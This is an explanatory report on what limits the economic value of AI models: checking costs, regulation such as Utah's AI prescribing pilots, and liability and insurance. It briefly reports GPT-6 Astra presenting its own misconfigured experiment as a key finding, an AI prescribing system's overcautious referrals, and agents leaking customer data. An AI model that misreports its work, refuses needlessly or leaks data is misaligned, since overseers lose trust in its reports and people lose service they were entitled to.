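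The formula assumes that rejected work is worthless, which understates the time saved. If the expert can repair a failed output in half the time it would take to start again, the seven-hour task takes 1 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 2.75 hours on average. The formula also assumes that one hour is enough to find every fault, which is optimistic. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed this, because finding the mistake required looking at the settings or the raw runs.

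### Adding the cost of missed errors

Some errors get past the check, and they can cost more than the saved time is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that using the model saves an expert 2.5 hours at $60 an hour, or $150, but adds a 0.2% chance of an undetected error costing $100,000. The expected loss from such errors is 0.002 × $100,000 = $200, so the firm loses $50 per task on average.

In this example, using the model costs more than it saves once the added risk exceeds 0.15%, or about one task in 670. Few firms could measure a risk that small. If no serious error occurs in n independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.15%, a firm would need about 2,000 tasks without a serious error.

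Benchmarks are far too small to measure rare errors. A model that answered all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond correctly could still have a true error rate of up to 1.5% on questions of the same kind. The test was not meant to measure such errors, but they can matter more than the difference between a score of 90% and one of 95% in work where one mistake is very expensive.

### OpenAI's own estimate for GDPval

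Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar calculation with measured times. On the 220 public tasks, professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do the work, and graders needed 109 minutes to assess a result. They used the model's win rate against the human professional as the acceptance rate. The table shows how many times faster the work becomes under three assumptions:

| Model | Win rate | Raw speed | Try once, then do it by hand | Keep trying until one is good enough |
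|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Raw speed is the professional's time divided by the model's, which assumes that every output is usable and needs no checking. By this measure, GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the professional. Once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures, the ratio falls to 1.12, a saving of about 11% of the working time. GPT-4o has the highest raw speed of the four models, but the expert loses time by using it.

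GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes per task, and the review takes 109. The expert then redoes 61% of the tasks at 404 minutes each, which brings the average to 360 minutes per task. Dividing 404 by 360 gives GPT-5's figure of 1.12. With these times, the break-even acceptance rate is about 27%, nearly twice the 14% in the example with one hour of checking.

Cost savings are somewhat larger. GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than a professional before the cost of checking is counted. With checking included, it is 1.18 times cheaper with one attempt and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated attempts.

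The review time may be too high. Graders saw the task for the first time and compared at least two deliverables, while an expert who delegates a task already knows what it involves. With an hour of checking, GPT-5's ratio for a single attempt would be about 1.3. Patwardhan and colleagues add that they counted no time for reviewing the human's work, which a supervisor would often check too.

Beating a professional is also a stricter standard than being usable. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables and judged about 29% unfit for use. They rated most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the human's, and in 23% of cases they preferred the model's. If the 61% of comparisons that GPT-5 didn't win were all losses, only about 18% of its outputs were unusable. An expert who accepted everything else would finish about 2.2 times as fast as without the model. The choice of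 standard therefore matters more here than the difference between o3 and GPT-5.

The figures for repeated attempts depend on the questionable assumption that every new attempt has the same chance of success. Judging by METR's data on repeated software tasks, a model may succeed every time on some tasks and never on others. In the extreme case, GPT-5 would always succeed on 39% of the tasks and always fail on the rest. A second attempt would then add another review without completing any more tasks, and the ratio would fall to 0.94, meaning that using the model would be slower than doing the work by hand. However, Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their calculation understates the model's benefit, because a professional would improve the instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing.

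GDPval acknowledges that the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables, or up to 1.8% of all its outputs, were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If a reviewer missed one in ten, the chance of a catastrophic error getting through would be about 0.18%, close to the 0.2% assumed above. Professionals make serious mistakes too, and nobody rated their deliverables this way, so the added risk could be smaller.

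GPT-5 is now several generations old, and newer models win far more often. GPT-5.2 Pro later reached a 60% win rate, which would give a ratio of about 1.5 for a single attempt if the times stayed the same. As long as an expert spends 109 minutes on each review, the ratio could not exceed about 3.7, even with a 100% win rate. All of these ratios are calculated, and only trials that time people with and without a model can show whether the savings occur in practice.

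### Twenty scripts for one statistics contest

The severity of failures matters as well as their frequency. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* by entering OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 in a 2016 statistics contest. Entrants had to estimate the effect of a treatment from studies that did not assign it at random. Each entry was a single program, which the organisers ran on 7,700 datasets. They had simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effect in each.

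The human entrants, teams of statisticians with PhDs, received a description of the datasets but could not see them. Perrett and colleagues gave the model the same description and had it write 20 separate scripts:

| Result | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 3 |
| Ran, with extreme errors | 5 |
| Ran, clearly worse than the human entries | 4 |
| About as accurate as middling human entries | 8 |

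The error measure was the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error across the datasets. Its unit was the standard deviation of the outcome, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 on this scale large. The five worst scripts had errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion. The human entries varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.029.

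A pass rate would be 8 out of 20, or 40%, and would count a script that crashed the same as one that was wrong by billions. An average error is no better, because for the 17 scripts that ran it is about 19 billion, which isn't representative of any of them. The measure also exaggerates occasional failures, because squaring the errors lets a few datasets with very large errors outweigh thousands of accurate results.

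A smaller error can do more harm than a larger one. A script that crashes wastes a few minutes, and any statistician would throw out an effect of 100 billion standard deviations. The script with an error of about 3 is more dangerous because its results were wrong in the same direction almost everywhere, by 2.8 on average, and someone without much training might believe them.

A single automatic check can miss an absurd result. A 95% interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time, and one of the two worst scripts came close to that rate, but its intervals were more than 65 billion standard deviations wide.

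The eight good scripts all used an established software package for a method called causal forests. In the others that ran, the model wrote a weighting method from scratch and made subtle mistakes, such as giving extra weight to the observations with the most error. Telling the model to use the package might therefore have prevented most of the failures. Perrett and colleagues reply that writing such an instruction takes expertise, so the person who wrote it would deserve the credit. That is a fair answer to the claim that the model can replace an expert, but it matters less to a firm that already employs a statistician and wants to save her time.

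The study covers one model and one task, and each script was a single attempt. The model had no data to test its code on, and since three scripts didn't run, it apparently didn't test them on made-up data either. The human teams also couldn't see the data, but they could have tested their programs on data they invented. A current coding agent normally runs its code and fixes the errors it finds. The test therefore measures how much the model's first drafts varied, and probably overstates how much its work would vary in an ordinary workflow.

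A firm could also have caught most of these failures cheaply by simulating data with a known effect, as the organisers did, running all 20 scripts on it and discarding those that did not recover that effect. A computer could do this far faster than a statistician could read the scripts.

### When a machine can do the checking

Automatic checking makes many failed attempts affordable. Suppose each attempt costs $5 and a model succeeds on 2% of them, so a success takes 50 attempts on average. If an expert spends an hour on each check at $60, one accepted result costs 50 × ($5 + $60) = $3,250. If a computer can check each attempt for a cent, the result costs about $250, even though the model's success rate is the same.

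Mathematical proof is the clearest example. In formal verification, someone writes a precise statement of what a program must do and then proves that the program always does it. A small, trusted program checks every step of the proof. Formal verification used to take experts years. Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that it has long been the gold standard for correct software but too expensive for almost everyone.

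Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to check for crashes. A fuzz test can only show that the program didn't crash on the inputs tried. Claude turned the tests into formal statements and proved that no input up to a set size would cause a crash.

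The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. No team of people could review that much text at a reasonable price, but nobody has to, because the proof checker accepts or rejects each proof, and a rejected proof does no harm. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

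By the formula, the value of this work has risen a great deal. The human time H amounts to years, the human part of c is small, and the acceptance rate per attempt hardly matters. However, only the proofs take little human time to check. The bug fixes are ordinary code changes, and a maintainer still has to decide whether to merge each one.

The guarantees are also narrow. They cover 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of Linux and one type of processor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They mostly establish that a program won't crash or misuse memory, not that its output is correct. In one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard.

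Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but their point holds regardless. In one case they discuss, an Anthropic engineer had Opus 5.5 write a formal version of some of the company's software, which led to 16 changes that fixed real bugs. They welcome the result as a way of finding bugs, but a proof about the formal version doesn't establish that the software is correct, because the formal version may leave something out or the requirement may be the wrong one.

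A payroll program could be proven never to crash and still apply last year's tax rates. To rule that out, someone who knows the tax rules has to write the correct requirement or at least read it carefully. The time this takes is part of the checking cost, though a firm may have to spend it only once for a program that runs every month.

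## Compliance: privacy rules, approvals and record-keeping

A firm can usually decide how carefully to check a model's work, but in medicine, banking and hiring, the law sets some of the requirements. Rules can limit the data a model receives and require human approval of its output, records of what it did, and new tests when the system changes. Each of these rules lowers or delays the model's economic value without changing its score on GPQA or any other benchmark.

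### How rules become costs and delays

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters. Under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, the hospital needs a written contract with an outside company before that company may handle identifiable patient records on its behalf. Until both sides sign, a doctor can give the model only text without names, exact dates and other identifiers. If a letter takes 12 minutes by hand and 4 minutes with a model that can read the record, the model saves 8 minutes. If removing the identifiers and putting them back takes another 6 minutes, it saves only 2. The hospital may therefore do better with a model that its contract already covers than with one that scores a few points higher on GPQA but isn't covered.

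Each approval takes a person's time, and cases queue until that person is free. A physician may need only three minutes to approve a prescription but not get to it until the next morning, so the patient gains little from a model that answers in seconds. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Organisations using these systems must assign the oversight to people with the right training and authority.

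The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Most of the cost of record-keeping is fixed, so firms with few cases pay more per case. The logs can contain personal data, which the firm has to protect.

Repeated validation is a particular problem for AI because the models change so fast. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, US bank regulators told banks to have people independent of the developers validate their models, and to review each model at least once a year. Regulators have since relaxed this. In October 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told community banks that it did not require validation every year. For medical devices, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since the end of 2022 to approve a plan for future changes along with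 the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new application.

If a bank takes three months to validate a model and then uses it for a year, the model is between three and fifteen months old while in use. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose almost tenfold in the nine months to November 2026, so the bank could be working with a far weaker model than the one at the top of the leaderboard.

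Uncertainty about the rules can also delay a purchase. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A firm planning a new system then could not be sure when it would have to comply.

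### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI system prescribe acne treatments. Nolla Health offers the treatments through an app to adults with mild to moderate acne. Patients verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. Patients who need anything else go to a clinician.

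Practising medicine in Utah normally requires a licence. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such rules for a limited period, together with the agency that enforces them. The contract for the acne pilot, Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and contains all four kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | What Nolla has to do |
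|---|---|
| Data | It may not sell patient data or pass it on, except for purposes such as hosting, filling prescriptions and audits |
| Approval | It must follow the oversight plan it agreed with the state |
| Records | It must report to the state, which receives monthly figures on patients and outcomes |
| Changes | It needs a signed amendment to change its methods or safety procedures |

Federal law still applies under the contract. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission before the pilot began. The company may therefore need federal approval as well as state approval.

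Published accounts describe oversight loosening in three stages, but they differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes approval by one physician for the first 100 patients, daily reviews after the fact for 500, and then weekly reviews of a sample. According to the company's announcement, quoted by ABC News, two physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, every case is reviewed at least weekly up to 500 patients, and then a 10% sample is reviewed monthly. In the last stage, a physician also reviews every case with an escalation or a side effect.

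To see how the saving grows, suppose that a physician would need 10 minutes to assess a patient online without the AI, and that each review takes 3 minutes. Suppose also that 5% of cases involve an escalation or a side effect. With the company's version of the stages, the physicians' time per patient would be:

| Stage | Review | Physician minutes | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription | 6 | 4 |
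| Up to 500 patients | One physician reviews each case afterwards | 3 | 7 |
| Later patients | 10% sample, plus escalations and side effects | 0.4 | 9.6 |

These figures leave out the time physicians spend answering patients' messages and treating escalated cases. If only one physician approves each prescription in the first stage, as ASCO AI in Oncology reports, moving to the second stage saves no physician time. It removes the patient's wait, but a physician who finds a mistake can then only limit the harm.

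The company is unlikely to earn much from the early stages. At the introductory price of $4.99 a month, 500 patients would bring in about $30,000 a year, which has to cover the physicians, the reports to the state and all other costs. The main value of these patients to Nolla is probably the evidence they provide for looser oversight.

### What the evidence can justify

Before each new stage, Nolla must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

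The agreement target is fairly informative even with 100 patients. If each patient gets one prescription and physicians would agree with the AI 90% of the time in the long run, the AI has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would miss the target about 21% of the time, so the rule may also hold back a system that is good enough. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

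A physician's agreement with the AI doesn't show that the AI was right, because a physician who sees its suggestion first may approve a reasonable treatment without asking whether another would work better. Fadul is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, so some of the evidence comes from people with an interest in the result.

The target for serious adverse events is much weaker. If one patient in 1,000 had such an event, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. This matters less for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm, than it would for blood thinners. The state and the company have limited the possible harm mainly by choosing an easy condition and a short list of treatments.

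### Seven months in the first stage

In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic has used AI since around the start of 2026 to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

Seven months after the start, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner has to authorise every renewal. One reason may be the number of cases required. The law firm Dinsmore reports in *The Chatbot Will See You Now* that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. A class with ten renewals a week would need almost six months to reach 250. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the requirement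 as 250 patients in total, which would take far less time.

A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, $4 pays for 96 seconds. A careful review probably takes longer, so the service can hardly make money at this price until the state lets the company review fewer cases.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports encouraging but limited results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

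The 97% is generous because only the disagreements went to a second physician, whose opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. A fairer test would also send a second physician a random sample of the approved renewals, to find out how often the first had missed something.

The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a clinician. Physicians considered 31% of its clinical referrals overcautious. If that share holds for all its referrals, about 9% of patients saw a clinician unnecessarily, and better tuning could raise the share of renewals the AI handles from 72% to about 81%. Looser state rules alone would not remove these referrals, because they result from how the AI is tuned.

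About three months into the pilot, Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases, once it knew more about safety. That order makes sense for protecting patients, but a slow first phase also delays any answer about economic value. Neither the state's update nor the published results say how much the reviews cost.

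Disputes over who should have a say also took up officials' time. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, and the board, which had learned of the pilot only after it went live, called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) is dated one day after the letter. The state has since formed a working group with the board, and board members helped plan the acne pilot.

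Utah may also run short of people to judge applications. In a set of slides, the state asks outside experts to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. Better models will probably bring more proposals, since more companies will have something worth submitting.

### How much work could models speed up?

Acne treatment and prescription renewal are narrow medical services. For the whole economy, the closest thing to an estimate of what privacy rules hold back comes from Wan and colleagues. Their occupation tests predicted GDPval scores moderately well, and they also estimated exposure, which is how much working time a technology could save on a task, whether or not anyone uses it.

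The researchers estimated time savings by having a language model play a worker in an interview with a labour economist, and did not time any real workers. The model generated a job title, an employer and years of experience, described the task in detail, and broke it into steps with a time for each. It was then given an example of a chatbot's answer to a request from that job and estimated how many minutes a chatbot of that quality would save on each step. For example, it estimated that a programmer would take 60 minutes to design a workflow diagram and that the chatbot would save 25 of them. The researchers ran the interview three times per task and took the median saving.

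Assessing a task step by step can give a very different estimate from rating it as a whole. An older method, in which a model rates a whole task on an automation scale, gave a saving of 80–100% for taking restaurant reservations. The simulated restaurant host estimated 0–25%, partly because a chatbot without access to the restaurant's waiting list can't update it or call guests when a table is free.

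In the simulation, models could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of an occupation's tasks in 46.6% of the 857 occupations compared. The older method gave 68.7%. Wan and colleagues think their figure is more realistic because it is based on answers that a model actually gave. The simulation's figure may still be too high if the simulated workers allowed too little time for checking, or too low for today's agents because the simulation covered only chatbots.

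Wan and colleagues then compared the estimates with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Across all occupations, a model could save at least a quarter of the time on 7,159 tasks, but 79.4% of those tasks had little or no observed Claude usage.

That is weaker evidence of unused potential than it appears. Workers may use ChatGPT or another product for the same tasks. In addition, a task counted as used only if it made up at least 0.0025% of work-related traffic on Claude.ai, or about one conversation in 40,000. The O*NET database lists about 18 tasks per occupation. If Claude's users were distributed across occupations like the roughly 160 million US workers, and used it equally for all their tasks, an occupation would need more than 70,000 members for its tasks to reach that level. Many occupations are smaller, so their tasks could look unused even if their members used Claude as much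 as everyone else.

In the simulation, physical work was the most common reason a chatbot would save little time on a task. Live interaction, real-time monitoring, privacy constraints and proprietary systems also accounted for a substantial share. Wan and colleagues single out privacy constraints and proprietary systems as the main obstacles that are not inherent to chatbots.

A model playing a worker generated these reasons, and another model sorted them into categories. Nobody observed a privacy rule stopping a real employee from using AI. Models are trained on many documents that mention privacy as a concern, so they may list it even where a simple contract would solve the problem. Proprietary systems are only partly a compliance matter. A company may block access to its stock system for security reasons, or the system may have no way to connect to a chatbot. The results are useful for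 deciding what to ask real workers, but they do not show how much value compliance rules hold back.

### Lost value or a fair price for harm?

Utah's programme rests on the view that slow rules keep useful AI from people who need it. Its director, Zachary Boyd, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that there is "a real danger" of regulators getting stuck. Acne goes untreated while a patient waits weeks for a dermatologist, and a patient who can't get a prescription renewed may stop taking a medicine that works. These losses are easy to overlook because no one reports them as AI incidents. If a physician approves almost everything the AI recommends, the approval adds a cost and prevents very little harm.

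The opposing view is that rules make a company bear risks it could otherwise leave to patients or customers. Benchmarks mostly ignore these risks. An agent that gives one customer another's phone number, as agents often did in CRMArena-Pro's confidentiality tests, may still score well on task completion. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, thought the renewal pilot had meaningful safeguards and should not be dismissed out of hand. But she objected that there was little evidence of how well the system worked and no plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, and Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state's October expansion includes outside evaluators.

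Which view is right in a given case depends largely on how often a review prevents harm and how bad that harm would be. Suppose a review costs $8 and the typical harm it prevents is a rash that costs the patient $400 in treatment and discomfort. Reviews then pay for themselves only if at least one in 50 prevents a rash. If the harm is a hospital stay costing $40,000, one in 5,000 is enough.

A few hundred patients are enough to show whether reviewers catch serious mistakes in 2% of cases, but not whether the rate is one in 5,000. It is therefore reasonable to loosen oversight of acne creams after 500 uneventful cases, but the same record is weak evidence for loosening it on drugs that occasionally put people in hospital. For those drugs, regulators need far more cases or evidence from similar systems, and the model will save less time until they have it.

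## Liability: who pays for errors and how the risk is priced

When a mistake gets past every review, the customer may have to pay for it, or the bill may fall to the professional who signed the work, the deployer (the organisation using the model), the model's developer or an insurer. Two deployers can use the same model and make the same number of mistakes but lose very different amounts, depending on the law, their contracts and their insurance.

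### Dividing a loss

Under negligence law, people who owe others a duty of care must compensate them for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often even if they were careful. Contracts shift losses between the parties. A cap limits how much one party can owe the other, and an indemnity is a promise to cover certain losses of the other party.

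Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI product to prepare a tax return, and an error costs the client $100,000. The client recovers this from the firm. The AI vendor shares the blame, but its contract caps its liability at one year's fees, $24,000. The vendor pays that amount, the firm pays its $10,000 insurance deductible, and the firm's insurer pays the remaining $66,000. If the insurance policy excludes losses from AI, the firm pays $76,000.

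The client doesn't always recover the money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the client.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The page it linked to ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

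In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, for which the airline had to take reasonable care. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether suitable terms would have protected it.

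The airline could not have used GPQA to predict the error, because GPQA came out a year later. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists the case as a failure of AI reliability. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may have repeated a badly written script. In either case, asking the chatbot about every fare rule and comparing its answers with the website would have cost little and caught the error.

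### Invented citations

When a lawyer files a document citing cases that a chatbot invented, courts hold the lawyer responsible, not the chatbot's developer. In the first prominent US case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the judge fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the count as 712 in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had grown by about five cases a day to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The database includes cases in which the court only issued a warning and cases in which the party had no lawyer. It doesn't record how many filings were prepared with AI,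 so it can't show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong.

A test of legal research tools found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). GPQA could not have revealed this risk, because its questions never ask for a source.

Invented citations are also unusually easy to detect, because anyone with a legal database can check in a minute or so whether a case exists, and the opposing side has good reason to look. A subtle misreading of a real case is much harder to spot and may do more damage. The count therefore mostly reflects the AI errors that are easiest to prove, which may not be the most expensive.

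### Deloitte's partial refund

In July 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm gave the country's employment department a report that cited nonexistent academic papers and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment, Fortune (2025) reported. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, alerted the press. Deloitte had to revise the report and, according to CFO Dive, refunded more than A$97,000, or about 22%, of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

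In its apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes". According to the letterhead, a professional standards scheme limits the firm's liability, so even a client of a large firm may not recover its full loss.

Deloitte could have learned about the risk of invented references from a test that counted them in long reports, but not from a GPQA score. The firm's existing review procedures should still have caught the errors, and no test score would have shown that its staff would skip those procedures.

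### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Florida had already sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

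OpenAI is the defendant because it both develops ChatGPT and deploys it directly to the public. The courts have not yet decided whether it owes anything. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its social media platforms, but that covered claims by nearly every state, so it is a poor guide to what eight states might win.

Benchmarks of scientific knowledge have almost no bearing on these allegations. A model can answer medical exam questions correctly and still go along with a user's delusions over weeks of conversation. Safety tests are more relevant, but short ones can miss the problem. Trout and colleagues note that a refusal that holds on the first prompt often weakens by the tenth. Failures too rare for a test to find can still happen often on a large service. If one conversation in a million led to serious harm, a service with 100 million conversations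 a day would have about 100 such cases daily.

### Why a human still signs

A professional may have to sign a model's work, sometimes by law, even if the model makes fewer mistakes on average. For example, UNC Law Library describes a change to court rules under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

Insurance can also discourage a firm from switching to a model that makes fewer mistakes than a professional. Suppose a professional makes a serious mistake in 2% of files and a model in 1%, and each mistake costs $30,000. The expected loss is $600 per file with the professional and $300 with the model. If the firm's insurance covers human mistakes above a $5,000 deductible but excludes AI, the firm's own expected loss is $100 per file with the professional and $300 with the model. Switching would halve the total loss, but the firm gains only if the model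 saves more than $200 per file in other costs. If an insurer covered the model on the same terms, the firm's expected loss with the model would fall to $50 per file.

Having a professional sign the model's draft combines the model's lower error rate with existing insurance, but only if the policy covers AI-assisted work and the professional reads the draft. As Deloitte's refund shows, a firm can issue a report without checking it properly. The client can then claim against the firm but has no protection from the error.

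### Software under the EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

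A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, even if another firm built the model. It can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, though it may be able to recover money from other liable firms. Manufacturers are also responsible for defects caused by software updates they control or by a lack of updates needed for safety. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Developers change their hosted models often, so many existing AI services may come under the new rules fairly soon.

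AI systems are hard for outsiders to examine, so the Directive sometimes eases the claimant's burden of proof. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume there is one. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

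The Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so Moffatt's airfare and the Australian department's fee would fall outside it. A company's production database deleted by a coding agent would also fall outside it, because the data is used for work. Psychological harm of the kind alleged against ChatGPT could qualify if it happened in the EU and a court found the product defective.

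A poor benchmark ranking would not by itself prove that a product is defective. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the existence of a better product is not enough to make it defective.

National negligence and contract law still apply to financial losses. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and argues for a new European approach. The Parliament's centrist groups disagree about whether to bring the rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

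### Exclusions and new policies

Insurers are both withdrawing cover for AI losses and selling new cover for them. A commercial general liability policy protects a business mainly against claims for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to attach a standard form that excludes all three kinds of claim when they arise from generative AI. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use this form or a similar one. By mid-year, filings in 49 states contained 2,369 records of such exclusions.

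Those filings don't show how many businesses have lost cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), thinks insurers will probably go on to adopt the exclusions, but they are still deciding how broad to make them. If an exclusion applies to any loss connected with generative AI, the policy may not cover work that people and models do together, even if a professional has signed it.

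The general liability exclusions would not have changed much for Air Canada or Deloitte, because their losses were financial. Other policies have gaps too. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* notes that technology errors-and-omissions policies, which cover faulty technology services, are meant for vendors of AI tools, not the businesses that use them. Many AI losses are neither clearly covered nor excluded, because the policy doesn't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and Trout and colleagues estimate that it accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026.

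*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers offering AI cover specialise. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against model drift, the gradual decline of a model's performance as real-world data change. Armilla emphasises hallucinations and broader AI liability, and Coalition covers responses to deepfakes. But the comparison relies largely on insurers' public statements, and the paper warns that the contracts may be narrower. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found no state-approved standalone product that replaces the excluded cover for US contractors.

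### One fault, a thousand claims

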